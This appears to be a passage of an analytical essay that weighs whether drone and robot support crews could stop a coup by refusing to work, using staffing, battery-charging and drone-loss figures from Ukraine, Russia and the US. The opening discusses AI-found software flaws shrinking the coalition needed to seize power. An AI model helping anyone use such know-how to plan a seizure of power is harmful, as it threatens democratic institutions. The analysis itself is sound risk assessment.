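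A more recent version of the argument does not involve robots. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post from May 2026, responds to Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had used to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic restricted access to the model and gave selected companies early use of it for defence. The post argues that as such models spread, they will shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause enough disruption for a coup. The group would find weaknesses in politically important computer systems and attack them during, say, a disputed election. It would then use its contacts in politics, the civil service or the security forces to claim authority.

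Drone crews can't stop this plan, because it doesn't need drones. But it does need the contacts, who can refuse. The author thinks that Mythos makes it easier to get the tools, find the weaknesses and time the attack, but doesn't extend this to claiming authority afterwards. A commenter who identified as a hacker doubted that even the hacking had been much of an obstacle. The commenter wrote that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the flaw they exploit rarely decides the outcome. The commenter was more worried about one company having sole access to such a model, and compared it to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup, since anyone who wants to take or keep power has a reason to capture it.

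### The facts in dispute

Rolf and Forethought could agree completely about how coups work and still disagree about whether support crews can stop them. Their disagreement comes down to these questions:

- How many people does it take to keep one machine working, and how many of them have to be near it? If a force of a few thousand machines needs a few thousand people, a plotter will struggle to choose them all himself.
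- How long can machines sit charged and armed, and what share of them would work when the plotters needed them?
- How fast would a force wear out if soldiers or civilians resisted it, and could the plotters get more batteries, drones, munitions and software without a supplier's help?
- Which support jobs can machines do now? Could an untrained person with an AI's instructions do the others?
- When governments or plotters have depended on technicians in a crisis, did the technicians know what was happening, and did they refuse?
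- Do contractors, foreigners and workers who see only part of the job refuse less often than soldiers and volunteers?
- How small does a crew have to be before a plotter can fill it with people he trusts? Automation could leave every remaining worker indispensable and still help him, if there are only twenty of them and he has picked all twenty.

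## How many people stand behind each machine

Rolf wrote that a Predator drone needs more people than a fighter aircraft, and another commenter in the thread supported him with figures of about 100 support personnel for an F-16 fighter, 168 for a Predator and 180 for the Predator's larger successor, the Reaper. Others replied that these figures don't measure the same thing. Every estimate of this kind has that problem, because it depends on who counts as support and whether the comparison is per aircraft, per hour of flying or per mission.

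### The Predator's 168 people

The Predator is a propeller-driven American drone that can carry missiles and fly for up to 24 hours. The US Air Force said it needed about 168 people to keep one in the air for 24 hours, according to a McClatchy newspaper story that pilots discussed in UASIT's forum thread *Contractors, UAVs, and the future of war* (2012). According to the story, the Air Force needed 300 people for a Global Hawk, a bigger surveillance drone, but fewer than 100 per mission for an F-16.

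The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published an official breakdown in its July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, the Board's chart covers one combat air patrol, meaning one aircraft over a given area at all hours. A Predator patrol took 76 maintainers and 52 analysts, who search the video for targets. A Global Hawk patrol took 108 maintainers and 96 analysts. Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of each patrol's staff. The Board also wrote that about a third of the staff process sensor data. Since 52 is 31 percent of 168, the chart and the newspaper story probably come from the same count.

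One patrol generally needs four Predators, three in the region and one at home for training. The 168 people behind a patrol therefore amount to 168 per aircraft in the air but 42 per aircraft owned. The comparison with the F-16 also depends on which of these measures is used, because the fighter can stay in the air for three to four hours, according to one of Rolf's critics.

| | Predator patrol | F-16 mission |
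|---|---|---|
| People | 168 | under 100 |
| Hours in the air | 24 | about 3.5 |
| People per aircraft in the air | 168 | under 100 |
| People per hour flown that day | 7 | under 29 |

The bottom row assumes that the F-16 flies once a day. If the same people could launch it four times a day, it would fly for a total of 14 hours and need about as many people per hour as the Predator. Rolf and his critics were therefore both right, because he was comparing people per aircraft in the air and they were comparing people per hour of flying.

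Neither ratio fits a coup very well, because a plotter may need only a few armed aircraft over the capital for one night, rather than round-the-clock surveillance of a province for years. He could do without most of the analysts, since he already knows where his targets are, and without the next day's shifts. He would still need some of the 76 maintainers to fuel, arm and launch the aircraft that night. A larger force would need many more people. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that supplies its combat aircraft, described the Predator and Reaper crews as keeping 60 aircraft in the air at all times. At 168 people per aircraft, that takes about 10,000 people.

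Some of those people were needed because the Air Force had fielded the drones in a hurry. The Defense Science Board explained that commanders had used the drones in ways nobody had planned for, and that when an automated system handles a new use badly, the usual response is to add staff. Developers had built the aircraft to demonstrate what a remotely piloted machine could do, and had given little thought to which jobs a computer could take over. When the Air Force rushed the drones to Iraq and Afghanistan, spare parts were often unavailable. Better planning could therefore have reduced the number of people per drone without any new kind of robot.

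More recent estimates are similar. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Richard Drake writes that older drones can require up to 150 to 200 people each, counting maintenance, pilot and targeting crews. He gives no source and may be repeating the Air Force's old figures.

The number of people behind each aircraft also depends on how much of the supporting organisation is counted. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) analyses military costs for Congress. Its *Interactive Force Structure Tool*, last updated in May 2025, counts the people in a combat unit, those in the units that support it, and a share of the military's administration. CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) gives an armoured brigade 4,200 people of its own and 17,450 when the other two groups are included. The army needs all of them in the long run,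 but a payroll clerk who refused to work on the night of a coup would not affect what happened that night.

### Ukraine's and Russia's drone forces

Small drones need far fewer people each than a Predator does. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, from spring 2026, cites official military statements that about 80,000 Ukrainian service members take part in drone operations "one way or another". About 15,000 of them belong to the Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate branch that Robert Brovdi commands. Ukraine keeps the number of pilots secret, but the branch was offering roughly one pilot post for every two posts that don't involve flying. Pilots and commanders told the newspaper that 25,000 to 40,000 people across all the services were flying drones in combat.

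These figures roughly agree. If 80,000 people include 25,000 pilots, there are 2.2 others for each pilot, close to the ratio in the recruiting offers, but if they include 40,000 pilots, there is only one. Vacancies are an imperfect guide to who already serves, because a branch short of mechanics will advertise for mechanics. The posts that don't involve flying also presumably include navigators, intelligence analysts and staff officers as well as support crew.

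The figure of 15,000 may be out of date. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia* reported that in autumn 2025 Brovdi announced a drive to double his branch to 30,000 pilots, maintenance crew and support staff. The newspaper still gave the figure as 15,000 the next spring, so either recruiting had gone slowly or nobody had released a new total. The branch has kept expanding. Stanovych (2026), in *Second drone brigade in two months*, cited unofficial sources who said another new brigade was already recruiting in September.

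About half of the vacancies in Brovdi's drive required skills that people already use in civilian jobs. Given a few months, a commander could therefore replace many of the people who refused to work for him, but a plotter who needed the drones the next day could not.

The Kyiv Post compares these forces with Italy's air force, which has 35,000 to 43,000 people and about 1,500 pilots. That is 22 to 28 other people per pilot, roughly ten times the Ukrainian ratio or more. But the Italian total includes cooks, weather forecasters and generals. A Ukrainian drone company inside an infantry brigade presumably relies on the brigade's cooks, who aren't counted as drone personnel.

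Russia's drone forces are larger. According to the Kyiv Independent, Brovdi said they had grown from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, with a target of 168,000 for the end of the year. As an enemy commander, Brovdi has reasons to overstate the threat, but Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata give almost the same figures in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026): 87,000 at the end of 2025 and a plan to reach 165,000. They are less sure than Brovdi that Russia will reach its target, because it was missing its monthly recruiting quotas.

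These totals are hard to compare with Ukraine's 80,000. Lee and Putiata count a separate branch of the Russian military, and Ukraine's equivalent branch has only about 15,000 people because most of its drone personnel belong to ordinary brigades. The chain of command matters more than either total in determining who could use drones in a coup. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the retired colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, identifies eight Russian drone brigades. Six belong to military districts or the airborne forces, and two are in the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, who is the president. Lee and Putiata report that one of these two, the 50th, had 1,300 people and was trying to grow to 7,000. A president who wanted to use drones at home would start with a brigade like that one, and would need the cooperation of its few thousand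 people rather than all 165,000.

### Workshops close to the front

Most repairs to a Ukrainian battalion's drones happen a short drive from the pilots. In his interviews for the Modern War Institute, Jorge Rivero found workshops of ten to twelve soldiers inside drone battalions. These soldiers diagnose faults, replace antennas and remote controls, 3D-print spare parts, and remove features that would transmit a drone's identity or location to the enemy. Some are explosives specialists who adapt mortar rounds and other munitions for drones. It takes them hours to make emergency repairs or to change frequencies when Russian units start jamming, while sending the drone or the problem up the chain of command could take days or weeks.

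Serhii Kuzan, a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis that virtually every Ukrainian unit now has a workshop like this, and that larger units have separate ones for FPV drones, reconnaissance drones and heavy bombers. The Kyiv Post reports dedicated drone units in more than 100 brigades and nearly 500 battalions and regiments. If only the brigades had workshops of the size Rivero saw, Ukraine would have at least 1,000 workshop technicians. If all the battalions and regiments did, it would have about 5,000 to 6,000.

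A whole drone force has many more support workers than a plotter could recruit one by one, but he wouldn't need them all. Forethought argued that a few battalions could be enough for a coup. The workshops of three such battalions, which do the skilled repair work, would employ between 30 and 36 people. The battalions also have many other support workers, including drivers, munitions technicians and the people who charge batteries.

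He could also take a workshop with him. Russian artillery and drones threaten any workshop near the front, so Ukraine has begun putting some workshops in vehicles. The Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a state-sponsored paramilitary group, has developed a mobile version with 3D printers and soldering stations. It costs about $36,000, holds two technicians and can run for up to two days without outside power.

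Figures from Ukraine suggest that if the technicians stopped work, a drone force would become less effective but could still fly, at least until its drones needed repairs or new settings. One commander, Andriy Khoma, told Kuzan that the effectiveness of his units' FPV missions was about 30 percent before they had workshops and 70 percent afterwards. If the workshops caused the whole improvement, a strike by their staff would cut a plotter's successful missions by more than half, but not to zero. The workshops probably didn't cause all of it. *Game of drones*, published in October 2025 by Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones in general rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent two years later. Pilots gained experience and makers improved the drones over the same period.

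### How Rubicon organizes its technicians

Ukraine's workshops developed unit by unit, with help from volunteers and private companies. Russia's defence minister ordered the creation of the Rubicon centre in August 2024, and it combines research, buying, training and combat under one command. Philip McCormick and Angel Davila, two US Army officers, compared the two for the Modern War Institute in 2026. They found that both countries had moved technicians and engineers close to the drone pilots, and that both quickly send the pilots' complaints back to the manufacturers. They conclude that the technology and the battlefield require this, regardless of a military's habits.

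Their reasoning depends on the two armies having reached the same answer independently, which isn't quite what happened. Lee and Putiata describe Rubicon as partly a reaction to Ukraine's drone units, and Brovdi complains that Russia is copying his. The two armies are also fighting each other, over the same ground and through the same jamming. An army that faced only protesters or lightly armed guards might leave its technicians at a depot, because no enemy would be changing the jamming frequencies every week.

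The number of support staff at Rubicon depends heavily on whether support posts inside combat units are counted. The centre had about 5,000 people by spring 2026. Lee and Putiata put only about 700 of them in training and support, with most of the rest in combat units, but those units have their own support staff. A standard detachment has grown from 149 posts in early 2025 to 474 now, partly so that it can operate more independently and avoid supply bottlenecks. Its posts include an ordnance group, a maintenance group, a support platoon and a medical evacuation group.

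The detachment has 62 flying teams, of which 30 fly FPV drones, 16 fly fixed-wing strike drones and 16 do reconnaissance or guide strikes. Each has between three and seven members. Subtracting the posts that Lee and Putiata list for command, flying, communications and defence against enemy drones leaves roughly 90 to 110 for the four support groups. That is fewer than two support posts for each flying team, although the teams presumably also contain people who prepare and arm the drones. The whole detachment has between seven and eight posts per team. (In April 2025, when the detachments were smaller, they had filled only about 85 percent of their posts.)

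A detachment like this would suit a plotter, because one commander can move the pilots, armourers and mechanics together, and fewer people at other bases could stop him by refusing. But a hundred people who work together every day can also find out what the others think, which in Singh's theory is most of the difficulty in refusing. The Russian government seems to have considered the loyalty of these crews, since one of Rubicon's seven deputy commanders handles political affairs and counterintelligence for the FSB, the country's security service.

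McCormick and Davila want the US Army to train drone pilots to do more of the simple maintenance themselves, including managing batteries, swapping parts and fixing common faults. Workshops would handle electronics, software and harder repairs, with authority to decide on the spot whether to fix a drone or strip it for parts. Technicians can use the working camera, motors and radio from a drone with a ruined frame to repair others. These changes would make a force more resilient in war, but they would also weaken the technicians' power to refuse, because pilots could carry on without them for a while.

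### More than 250 kinds of drone

People in a Ukrainian workshop have to understand an unusual number of machines, because the Unmanned Systems Forces use more than 250 models of drone, according to OSW. At the start of the full-scale invasion the state didn't supply enough drones, so volunteers raised money and assembled them, often in home workshops. This dispersed production, which made it harder for Russia to destroy, and let makers tailor drones to particular units. It also left the units with different assembly methods, inconsistent operating procedures and uneven quality.

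Each additional drone model can mean another set of spare parts, another way of loading settings and another list of known faults for technicians to deal with. A fix for one model may not work on another. If 15,000 people use 250 models, that is an average of 60 people per model. Most of them will work with a handful of popular models, so some of the rarer ones may have very few people who know them well, and those people would be hard to replace if they refused to work.

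Ukraine has tried to reduce the variety of its drones. Since December 2024, suppliers have needed certificates showing that their drones meet technical standards. The rule slowed purchases when units needed replacements quickly, and it created new opportunities for corruption. If standardization succeeds, it will save labour and make technicians more interchangeable. This will help an army at war, but it will also make it easier to staff a coup with outsiders.

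### The crews behind ground robots

The variety is even greater among ground robots. Ukraine has about 550 models from 270 domestic manufacturers, according to *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026). The country ordered 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and wanted makers to produce 50,000 by the end of the year. If production were split evenly, 50,000 robots would be about 90 of each model. Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complained that the robots have "different parts, different nuts and bolts, different motors, different power connectors". A mechanic may therefore be unable to build one working robot from three broken ones by different makers.

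The mismatched parts are a problem because units expect to repair their ground robots and reuse them. Even a single supply run, such as the one made by the robot Dream, requires a pilot, a reconnaissance crew, loaders and mechanics.

Units that fight with ground robots often count the soldiers they have kept out of danger. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the NC13 strike unit in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said in October that its robots had saved 6,000 lives (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). That figure is the number of people whom robots replaced on strike missions. He explained that destroying a dugout and the infantry in it would take up to eight soldiers, and that NC13 sends two explosive robots instead.

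Zinkevych's figure measures risk, not labour saved, because it leaves out the people who prepare and drive the two robots. If six people do that work, the unit needs two fewer people than before, and if ten do, it needs two more. Either could be worthwhile, since eight soldiers stay out of a firefight. Those soldiers might have looked at the people in the dugout and decided not to shoot, and whoever drives the robots now makes that decision.

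Some of the support also comes from outside the unit. NC13 does only strike missions, while another unit, NOVA, uses robots for supply and evacuation across the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. In one of NC13's newer tactics, bomber drones drop explosive ground robots near their targets. Such an attack depends on two support crews, one for the robot and one for the bomber, and either could stop it by refusing to help.

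### When one pilot flies several machines

The US Air Force was trying to use fewer pilots per drone almost twenty years ago. It developed controls that let one pilot handle several Predators, but pilots could rarely manage more than two at a time, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Predator Pilot Shortage* (2008). Drake writes that most cheap drones still have one operator each.

Some Ukrainian units now need fewer pilots per drone. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a unit that flies heavy bomber drones, assigns up to five of them to one pilot. The targets are 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch point, so each bomber spends more than 25 minutes flying there and about as long flying back. Route-planning software handles the journey, and the pilot connects only for the few minutes it takes to line up the strike. If a strike takes five minutes, a pilot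 who used to be busy for nearly an hour has time for several more strikes. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar system for reconnaissance drones. The drone flies itself to an observation point, watches for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the operator only turns the camera.

The method suits long, uneventful flights. It works less well for ground robots, which have to cross cratered dirt roads. Robots from the company DevDroid drive themselves only over short stretches where they have lost their signal, and then the operator takes over again.

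When each pilot flies more machines, the support crew doesn't shrink as fast as the number of pilots. Suppose one pilot flies k machines and each machine needs s other people. The number of people per machine is then 1/k + s. Taking s as 2, from the recruiting ratio, a unit with 50 bombers and one pilot for each needs 150 people. If each pilot flies five bombers, the unit needs 110. The number of pilots falls by 80 percent, from 50 to 10, but the total staff falls by only 27 percent, and the number of other people per pilot rises from two to ten. The American figures imply an even smaller reduction in total staff. Pilots and sensor operators were less than 15 percent of a Predator patrol's 168 people, so cutting their number by 80 percent would save about 20 people at most.

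In practice, s would probably fall a little too, because software that plans routes also does some of a navigator's work. But an army short of pilots may use the software to fly more drones with the same pilots. If ten pilots fly 50 bombers instead of 10, they need five times as many batteries and bombs, and more people to handle them.

The change makes it much easier to find enough willing pilots for a plotter, who in the example needs 10 instead of 50. Pilots see the target through the camera, so they are the crew members most likely to realise that they are attacking their own parliament. The other 100 people can still refuse, but many of them will never see what the drones are aimed at.

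Technology could reduce the support work more directly. The Defense Science Board expected sensors that monitor an aircraft's condition to reduce maintenance staff, and software to help analysts. Sine Engineering argues that one of its automated FPV drones can do the work of up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions. If so, a unit would have up to nine fewer drones to test, configure and arm, even if each drone still took as much work as before. But this is a manufacturer's estimate for its own product. The company's chief executive also expects an AI drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm to cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone with automatic target tracking.

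The Board also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's job while everyone else's work stays the same. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, has made the same complaint about a current project to launch interceptor drones automatically from ground robots. He supports interceptors that pursue their targets without a pilot's help, but said that launching them this way creates technical problems and takes more people.

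## Charging batteries and supplying power in the field

Nearly every machine described so far, apart from the large American aircraft, runs on batteries, and somebody has to charge or change its pack before it can make another trip. Charging takes little electricity. Handling the packs is more of a burden, and getting them to the crews is the dangerous part.

### From loose cells to a charged pack

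An FPV battery is a pack of lithium-ion cells, each somewhat larger than an AA battery. The Ukrainian drone maker Wild Hornets builds its own packs from Samsung cells, joining blocks of 12 or 18 with metal strips and copper wire, according to the blog Isegoria. At a Pawell Power factory in western Ukraine, Kyiv Post found workers gluing, soldering, wiring and shrink-sealing packs. One worker used to service MiG-29 fighters. The company's founder says in Euromaidan Press' *Wow, send us another* that it can change a pack's frame or cable to fit a different drone within hours.

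The person charging a battery pack first checks its cells. A typical FPV pack has six groups of cells in series, and one group may reach full charge before the others. Rules from the Naval Postgraduate School (2014) require each lithium-polymer cell to stay between 3.2 and about 4.2 volts, because a lower voltage can ruin the cell and a higher one can start a fire. Six groups at 4.2 volts add up to 25.2 volts, but so do five at 4.15 and one at 4.45, so a charger that measured only the total would miss the dangerous group. A balance charger measures each group through a separate plug and evens out their voltages. The technical guide *Battery Handling Instructions* calls for a balance charge if the cells differ by more than 0.05 volts, and an ordinary charge otherwise.

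Charging and balancing a battery pack takes energy and time but very little labour. A person reads the voltages, plugs in the pack, unplugs it when it is full, labels it so that no crew takes an empty one, and boxes it for the trip. In winter, someone also has to keep it warm. Pawell Power's packs show the pilot how much charge is left, which saves some checking.

Somebody should also stay near the charger in case of fire. The drone trade site sUAS News (2017) advised watching packs while they charge and keeping flammable material at least five feet away. The handling guide says to keep packs in fireproof bags inside metal boxes with the lids open, because a closed box can explode if a pack inside catches fire. Marines at Camp Pendleton kept theirs in ammunition cans, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines certify operators for FPV combat drone missions*. One person can watch a hundred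 chargers in one room, but an army that spreads its charging over fifty dugouts, so that a single missile can't destroy it all, needs somebody at each dugout.

### The energy for a thousand sorties

A Ukrainian shop sells Kiborg's *FEi-6S2P 8000 mAh battery for FPV drone* for about $56. The pack is rated at 22.2 volts and 8 amp-hours, so it holds about 178 watt-hours. A similar Ukrainian-made pack from Flash Army holds about 173 watt-hours.

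Suppose a force flies 1,000 sorties a day and each uses one full pack. The packs hold 178 kilowatt-hours in total. If 85 percent of the electricity ends up in the batteries, the chargers draw 209 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 9 kilowatts around the clock. With a larger pack, such as GetFPV's *RobopowerUA 15000mAh 6S Li-Ion Battery XT60*, they would draw about 16 kilowatts for the same number of sorties.

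Few forces fly that much. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, estimated that a brigade in sustained combat needs 1,000 to 1,500 attack drones a week, according to the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation Media Roundtable*. Charging a Kiborg-sized pack for each would take less than 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Ukraine's armed forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. If all of them had carried this pack, charging them would have taken about 58 kilowatts, which two of the US Army's 30-kilowatt generators could supply. (Nobody charges them all in one place, and some drones need far bigger packs.)

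Charging also takes little fuel. A diesel generator running near full load produces roughly 3 kilowatt-hours per litre, so 1,000 sorties a day would take about 70 litres, weighing around 60 kilograms. The batteries weigh far more, and trucks have to bring new ones because an FPV strike destroys the battery along with the drone. A thousand Kiborg packs, at 870 grams each, weigh 870 kilograms, more than fourteen times as much as the fuel needed to charge them.

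The number of people needed depends on how long each pack takes to handle. At three minutes each, a thousand packs take 50 hours, which is about six people working eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, the work would take about two people, and at five minutes about ten. These times are guesses, but even five minutes is well below the 20 to 35 minutes that Taisra's workshop spends checking and configuring each drone.

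Charging batteries for 200 FPV drones for a single night would take about 42 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars hold, and ten hours of handling at three minutes a pack. Ordinary sockets in an office building could supply the electricity overnight. If the power company cut the building off, a small generator would be enough, and its noise might not matter to a plotter in his own capital. The people who supply electricity and fuel are therefore unlikely to be able to block a short coup.

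### Generators, vehicles and portable batteries

Crews at the front can't depend on mains electricity. Even well behind the front, Russian strikes left hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian civilians without power last winter, according to *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026). Ukraine's Nebokray mobile workshops, described in *Ukraine Deploys First Mobile Drone Repair Workshops to Frontlines* (Frolova), therefore bring a charging station in a heated container on a trailer.

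A Ukrainian commander called Lyutiy says in a report on the Pulitzer Center site that a drone crew closer to the enemy needs a generator and an EcoFlow, which is a portable battery with sockets. The crew also needs a Starlink satellite terminal, which uses power too. Drones destroyed fourteen of the vehicles in Lyutiy's unit near Pokrovsk in a short period, and his crews now try not to drive to their positions. Others still drive. Kirichenko's *From the frontline* describes a driver from the 110th Mechanized Brigade loading a pickup for a drone crew after midnight, in near-total darkness.

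A generator beside the crew saves some of those trips but can reveal the crew's position. McLachlan and Goodson (2025), in *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy*, report that one US brigade's 15- and 30-kilowatt generators often ran at less than 10 percent of capacity. The generators wasted fuel, were hard to move, and gave off noise and heat that an enemy could detect. In a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, another brigade connected its 30-kilowatt generators to large batteries and ran them for only six hours a day. Small teams used no generators and powered their radios and drones from a single storage module for 56 to 96 hours.

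McLachlan and Goodson want the army to distribute these modules the way it distributes water. Trucks would take full ones forward every 48 to 72 hours and bring empty ones back to be charged. The front would be quieter and need less fuel, but trucks would have to carry every module both ways.

Vehicles can also charge batteries. For an exercise in April 2026, Bell's brigade fitted its light trucks with inverters, which convert a vehicle's electricity into the kind a wall socket supplies. Bell said this gave every squad its own generator without a trailer, according to Defense One's *Could the Army’s light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (2026). A brigade of the 10th Mountain Division charged packs of under 1,000 watt-hours from a Humvee in the same way, and used a 200-watt generator for its drone platoon's larger packs, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Dominance in Contact*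 (2025). A 200-watt generator running all day could charge about 23 of the Kiborg packs.

Bell still wanted hybrid generators of up to 10 kilowatts. His attack drones would use less than a fifth of that, and he also has to power reconnaissance drones, radios and night-vision goggles.

Some power systems can already run without an attendant. In a 2026 naval exercise off Florida, researchers powered the control trailers for uncrewed boats and aircraft with what Clark (2026), in *ERDC, LEMA power the fight during FLEX 2026*, calls unmanned energy systems. People still have to set up such equipment. A photograph published by II MEF (2026), a Marine Corps command, shows a corporal and a contractor setting up solar panels for an experimental power trailer.

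### Machines that bring their batteries back

FPV drones don't fly for long. In the U.S. Army's *Eerie Company*, one US soldier says that the ones he had flown at Hohenfels in Germany, before the army got a better model, lasted at most eight to ten minutes. The army's own Kestrel lasts 13 minutes, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Developed Kestrel FPV Drones Effective Against Tank Surrogates*. A strike leaves no battery to collect, but in training the drones come back and their batteries accumulate. In DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026), soldiers described having nearly a dozen batteries for one FPV system, and the flight that the reporter watched lasted two minutes.

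Reconnaissance drones are meant to return from every flight, so their batteries can be recharged and reused. If a flight lasts f minutes and recharging a pack takes c minutes, keeping one drone in the air takes about 1 + c/f packs, and somebody has to change them 60/f times an hour. The RQ-28A, a small quadcopter that American infantry companies have used, can fly for up to 20 minutes in mild weather. If recharging takes an hour, it needs four packs and three changes an hour. The larger C-100 can fly for up to 74 minutes, so it needs two packs and less than one change an hour. Ukrainian crews need many chargers for this work. In January 2026, donors bought 120 charging hubs for a single unit, according to UNITED24's *Thanks to Your Support, the Achilles Unit Has Received 120 Charging Hubs* (2026).

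Heavy bombers carry bigger packs and fly longer. Those of Lasar's Group spend more than 50 minutes in the air on each mission. Ground robots can run longer still. Pawell Power's newest pack, which weighs about two kilograms, can drive a ground robot for a full day, the company and two robot operators told the Kyiv Post. Someone then has to change the battery only once a day, though the robot may need repairs much more often.

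Legged robots use far more energy than FPV drones. Boston Dynamics rates its four-legged Spot at about 90 minutes on a 564-watt-hour pack. In 2025 the robotics company Figure gave its humanoid, Figure 03, a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about five hours, so one charge takes as much energy as 13 FPV packs. Running a hundred of these humanoids around the clock would take about 54 kilowatts. That is nearly as much power, averaged over the year, as charging one FPV pack for every drone Ukraine used in 2025. A plotter with a hundred such robot soldiers would need that power supply and, unless the robots could plug themselves in or swap their own packs, people to change nearly 500 batteries a day.

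### What cold does to the work

During an exercise in Germany in the winter of 2025, the RQ-28A drone's flights fell from 20 minutes to four or five, according to Breaking Defense's *Frozen drones and robotic mules* (2025). At that rate, keeping one in the air would take several times the work, with 12 to 15 battery changes an hour instead of three and up to 16 packs instead of four. Somewhat fewer packs might be enough, since a pack that fails in the cold may not be empty.

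Larger drones coped better in the cold. Colonel Joshua Glonek, whose brigade flew them, said that the cold hardly affected the batteries of its medium- and long-range models, though freezing fog iced one model's propellers. He gave a milder overall figure in Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025), saying that freezing temperatures cut flight times in half. Major Maksym Taran of Ukraine's Rubizh brigade similarly says in ArmyInform's *In cold weather, FPVs are more capricious, bomb-droppers more stable* (2026) that cold sharply reduces an FPV drone's flight time, while bomber drones are more stable.

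Crews improvise ways to warm their battery packs. Ukrainian soldiers wrap them in heated shoe insoles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Secret Weapon Against Winter*, and a Russian operator in www1.ru's *Military figured out how to extend the life of drone joysticks* (2025) puts them in thermal bags with hand warmers. Batteries heat themselves in flight, so crews mainly need to warm them before take-off.

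Drone batteries have to be warmer to charge than to fly. According to the specifications for KeepPower's *6S1P-2150S Li-ion Battery Pack 21.6V 5000mAh*, the pack can power a drone at −20°C but must not be charged below freezing. In freezing weather, a crew in an unheated dugout can therefore use the pack, but somebody has to carry it to a warmer place to recharge it.

### Who else could charge the batteries

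If a battery crew refused to work, a commander could probably find replacements quickly. In the Small Wars Journal report, the 10th Mountain officers want one drone operator in every squad to handle battery changes and fire safety, and see no need for a dedicated drone maintenance technician in a battalion's support company. All Marines on an FPV course, including grenadiers and anti-armour gunners, learn battery management, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Marine Corps prepares the use of light attack FPV drones*. In the Pacific exercise, soldiers assembled the hybrid power systems with minimal instruction.

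Replacement crews would be slower at first. *Enabling the Scout* (Roubideaux, 2026), which draws on exercises in Germany, lists rearming and managing and replacing batteries among the most frequent causes of disruption when a small team launches its drones. Roubideaux wants crews to drill these tasks separately and to work out flight and charging times before a mission, so that they don't have to stop watching at a critical moment. If a junta used small reconnaissance drones to watch a capital in January, it would notice a refusal within minutes, when the drones came down and nobody changed their batteries. If it used FPV drones whose batteries were already charged, it would notice much later, provided that the batteries had not deteriorated in storage.

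The variety of batteries, like the variety of drones, makes experienced workers harder to replace. American officials are trying to reduce this variety. Army, Navy and Marine Corps programme leaders made standardization a priority at a joint industry day reported by DroneXL (2025). The 10th Mountain officers suggest starting with battery terminals and charging ports. They point out that NATO's draft standard for rifle magazines led many manufacturers to adopt a single design. With a standard plug, a soldier who had charged one drone could charge most of the others.

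## Losses, replacement drones and munitions

When a drone doesn't come back, its crew needs a new one, not just a fresh battery. The daily work this creates depends on how many sorties a force flies and how many of its drones fail to return.

### From sorties to working hours

The number of replacement drones a force needs each day is the number of sorties it flies multiplied by the share of sorties that lose a drone. At 1,000 sorties a day, a force needs 800 replacements if it loses drones on 80 percent of sorties, and 50 if it loses them on 5 percent. If each replacement takes half an hour to prepare, which is within the range for Taisra's workshop, the higher loss rate requires 400 hours of preparation a day, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts. The lower rate requires 25 hours, or three or four people.

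Losses here include drones that hit their targets, because the strike destroys them. For a force made up only of FPV drones, p is therefore close to 1, and 1,000 sorties use up nearly 1,000 drones. A loss rate of 5 percent makes sense only for drones that return, such as reconnaissance drones and heavy bombers, and even for them it is an assumption. Watling writes that armies must expect to lose reconnaissance drones steadily and "in moderate numbers", but gives no rate.

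Faulty deliveries add to the total. If a quarter of new drones can't take off, as on Jajcay's team, a unit that needs 800 working drones has to receive about 1,070, or fewer if its technicians can repair some of the faulty ones.

### How many drones the two armies use

Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 in 2025, according to Molloy. The first figure looks too low for 2024 as a whole. OSW reports that Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones that year (183,000 a month) and that the government signed contracts for 1.6 million (133,000 a month). Some of them will have sat in storage or arrived late, but probably not the more than nine in ten that Molloy's figure would require. OSW also estimates that one brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. If a hundred brigades used 300 each, they would use 30,000 FPV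 drones a month. Molloy's 10,000 may describe the start of the year or one type of drone, in which case the real increase was much less than twentyfold.

Production figures also conflict. Molloy counts 4.5 million FPV drones built in 2025, whereas OSW expected 4.5 million drones of all types, of which a little over 2 million would be FPVs.

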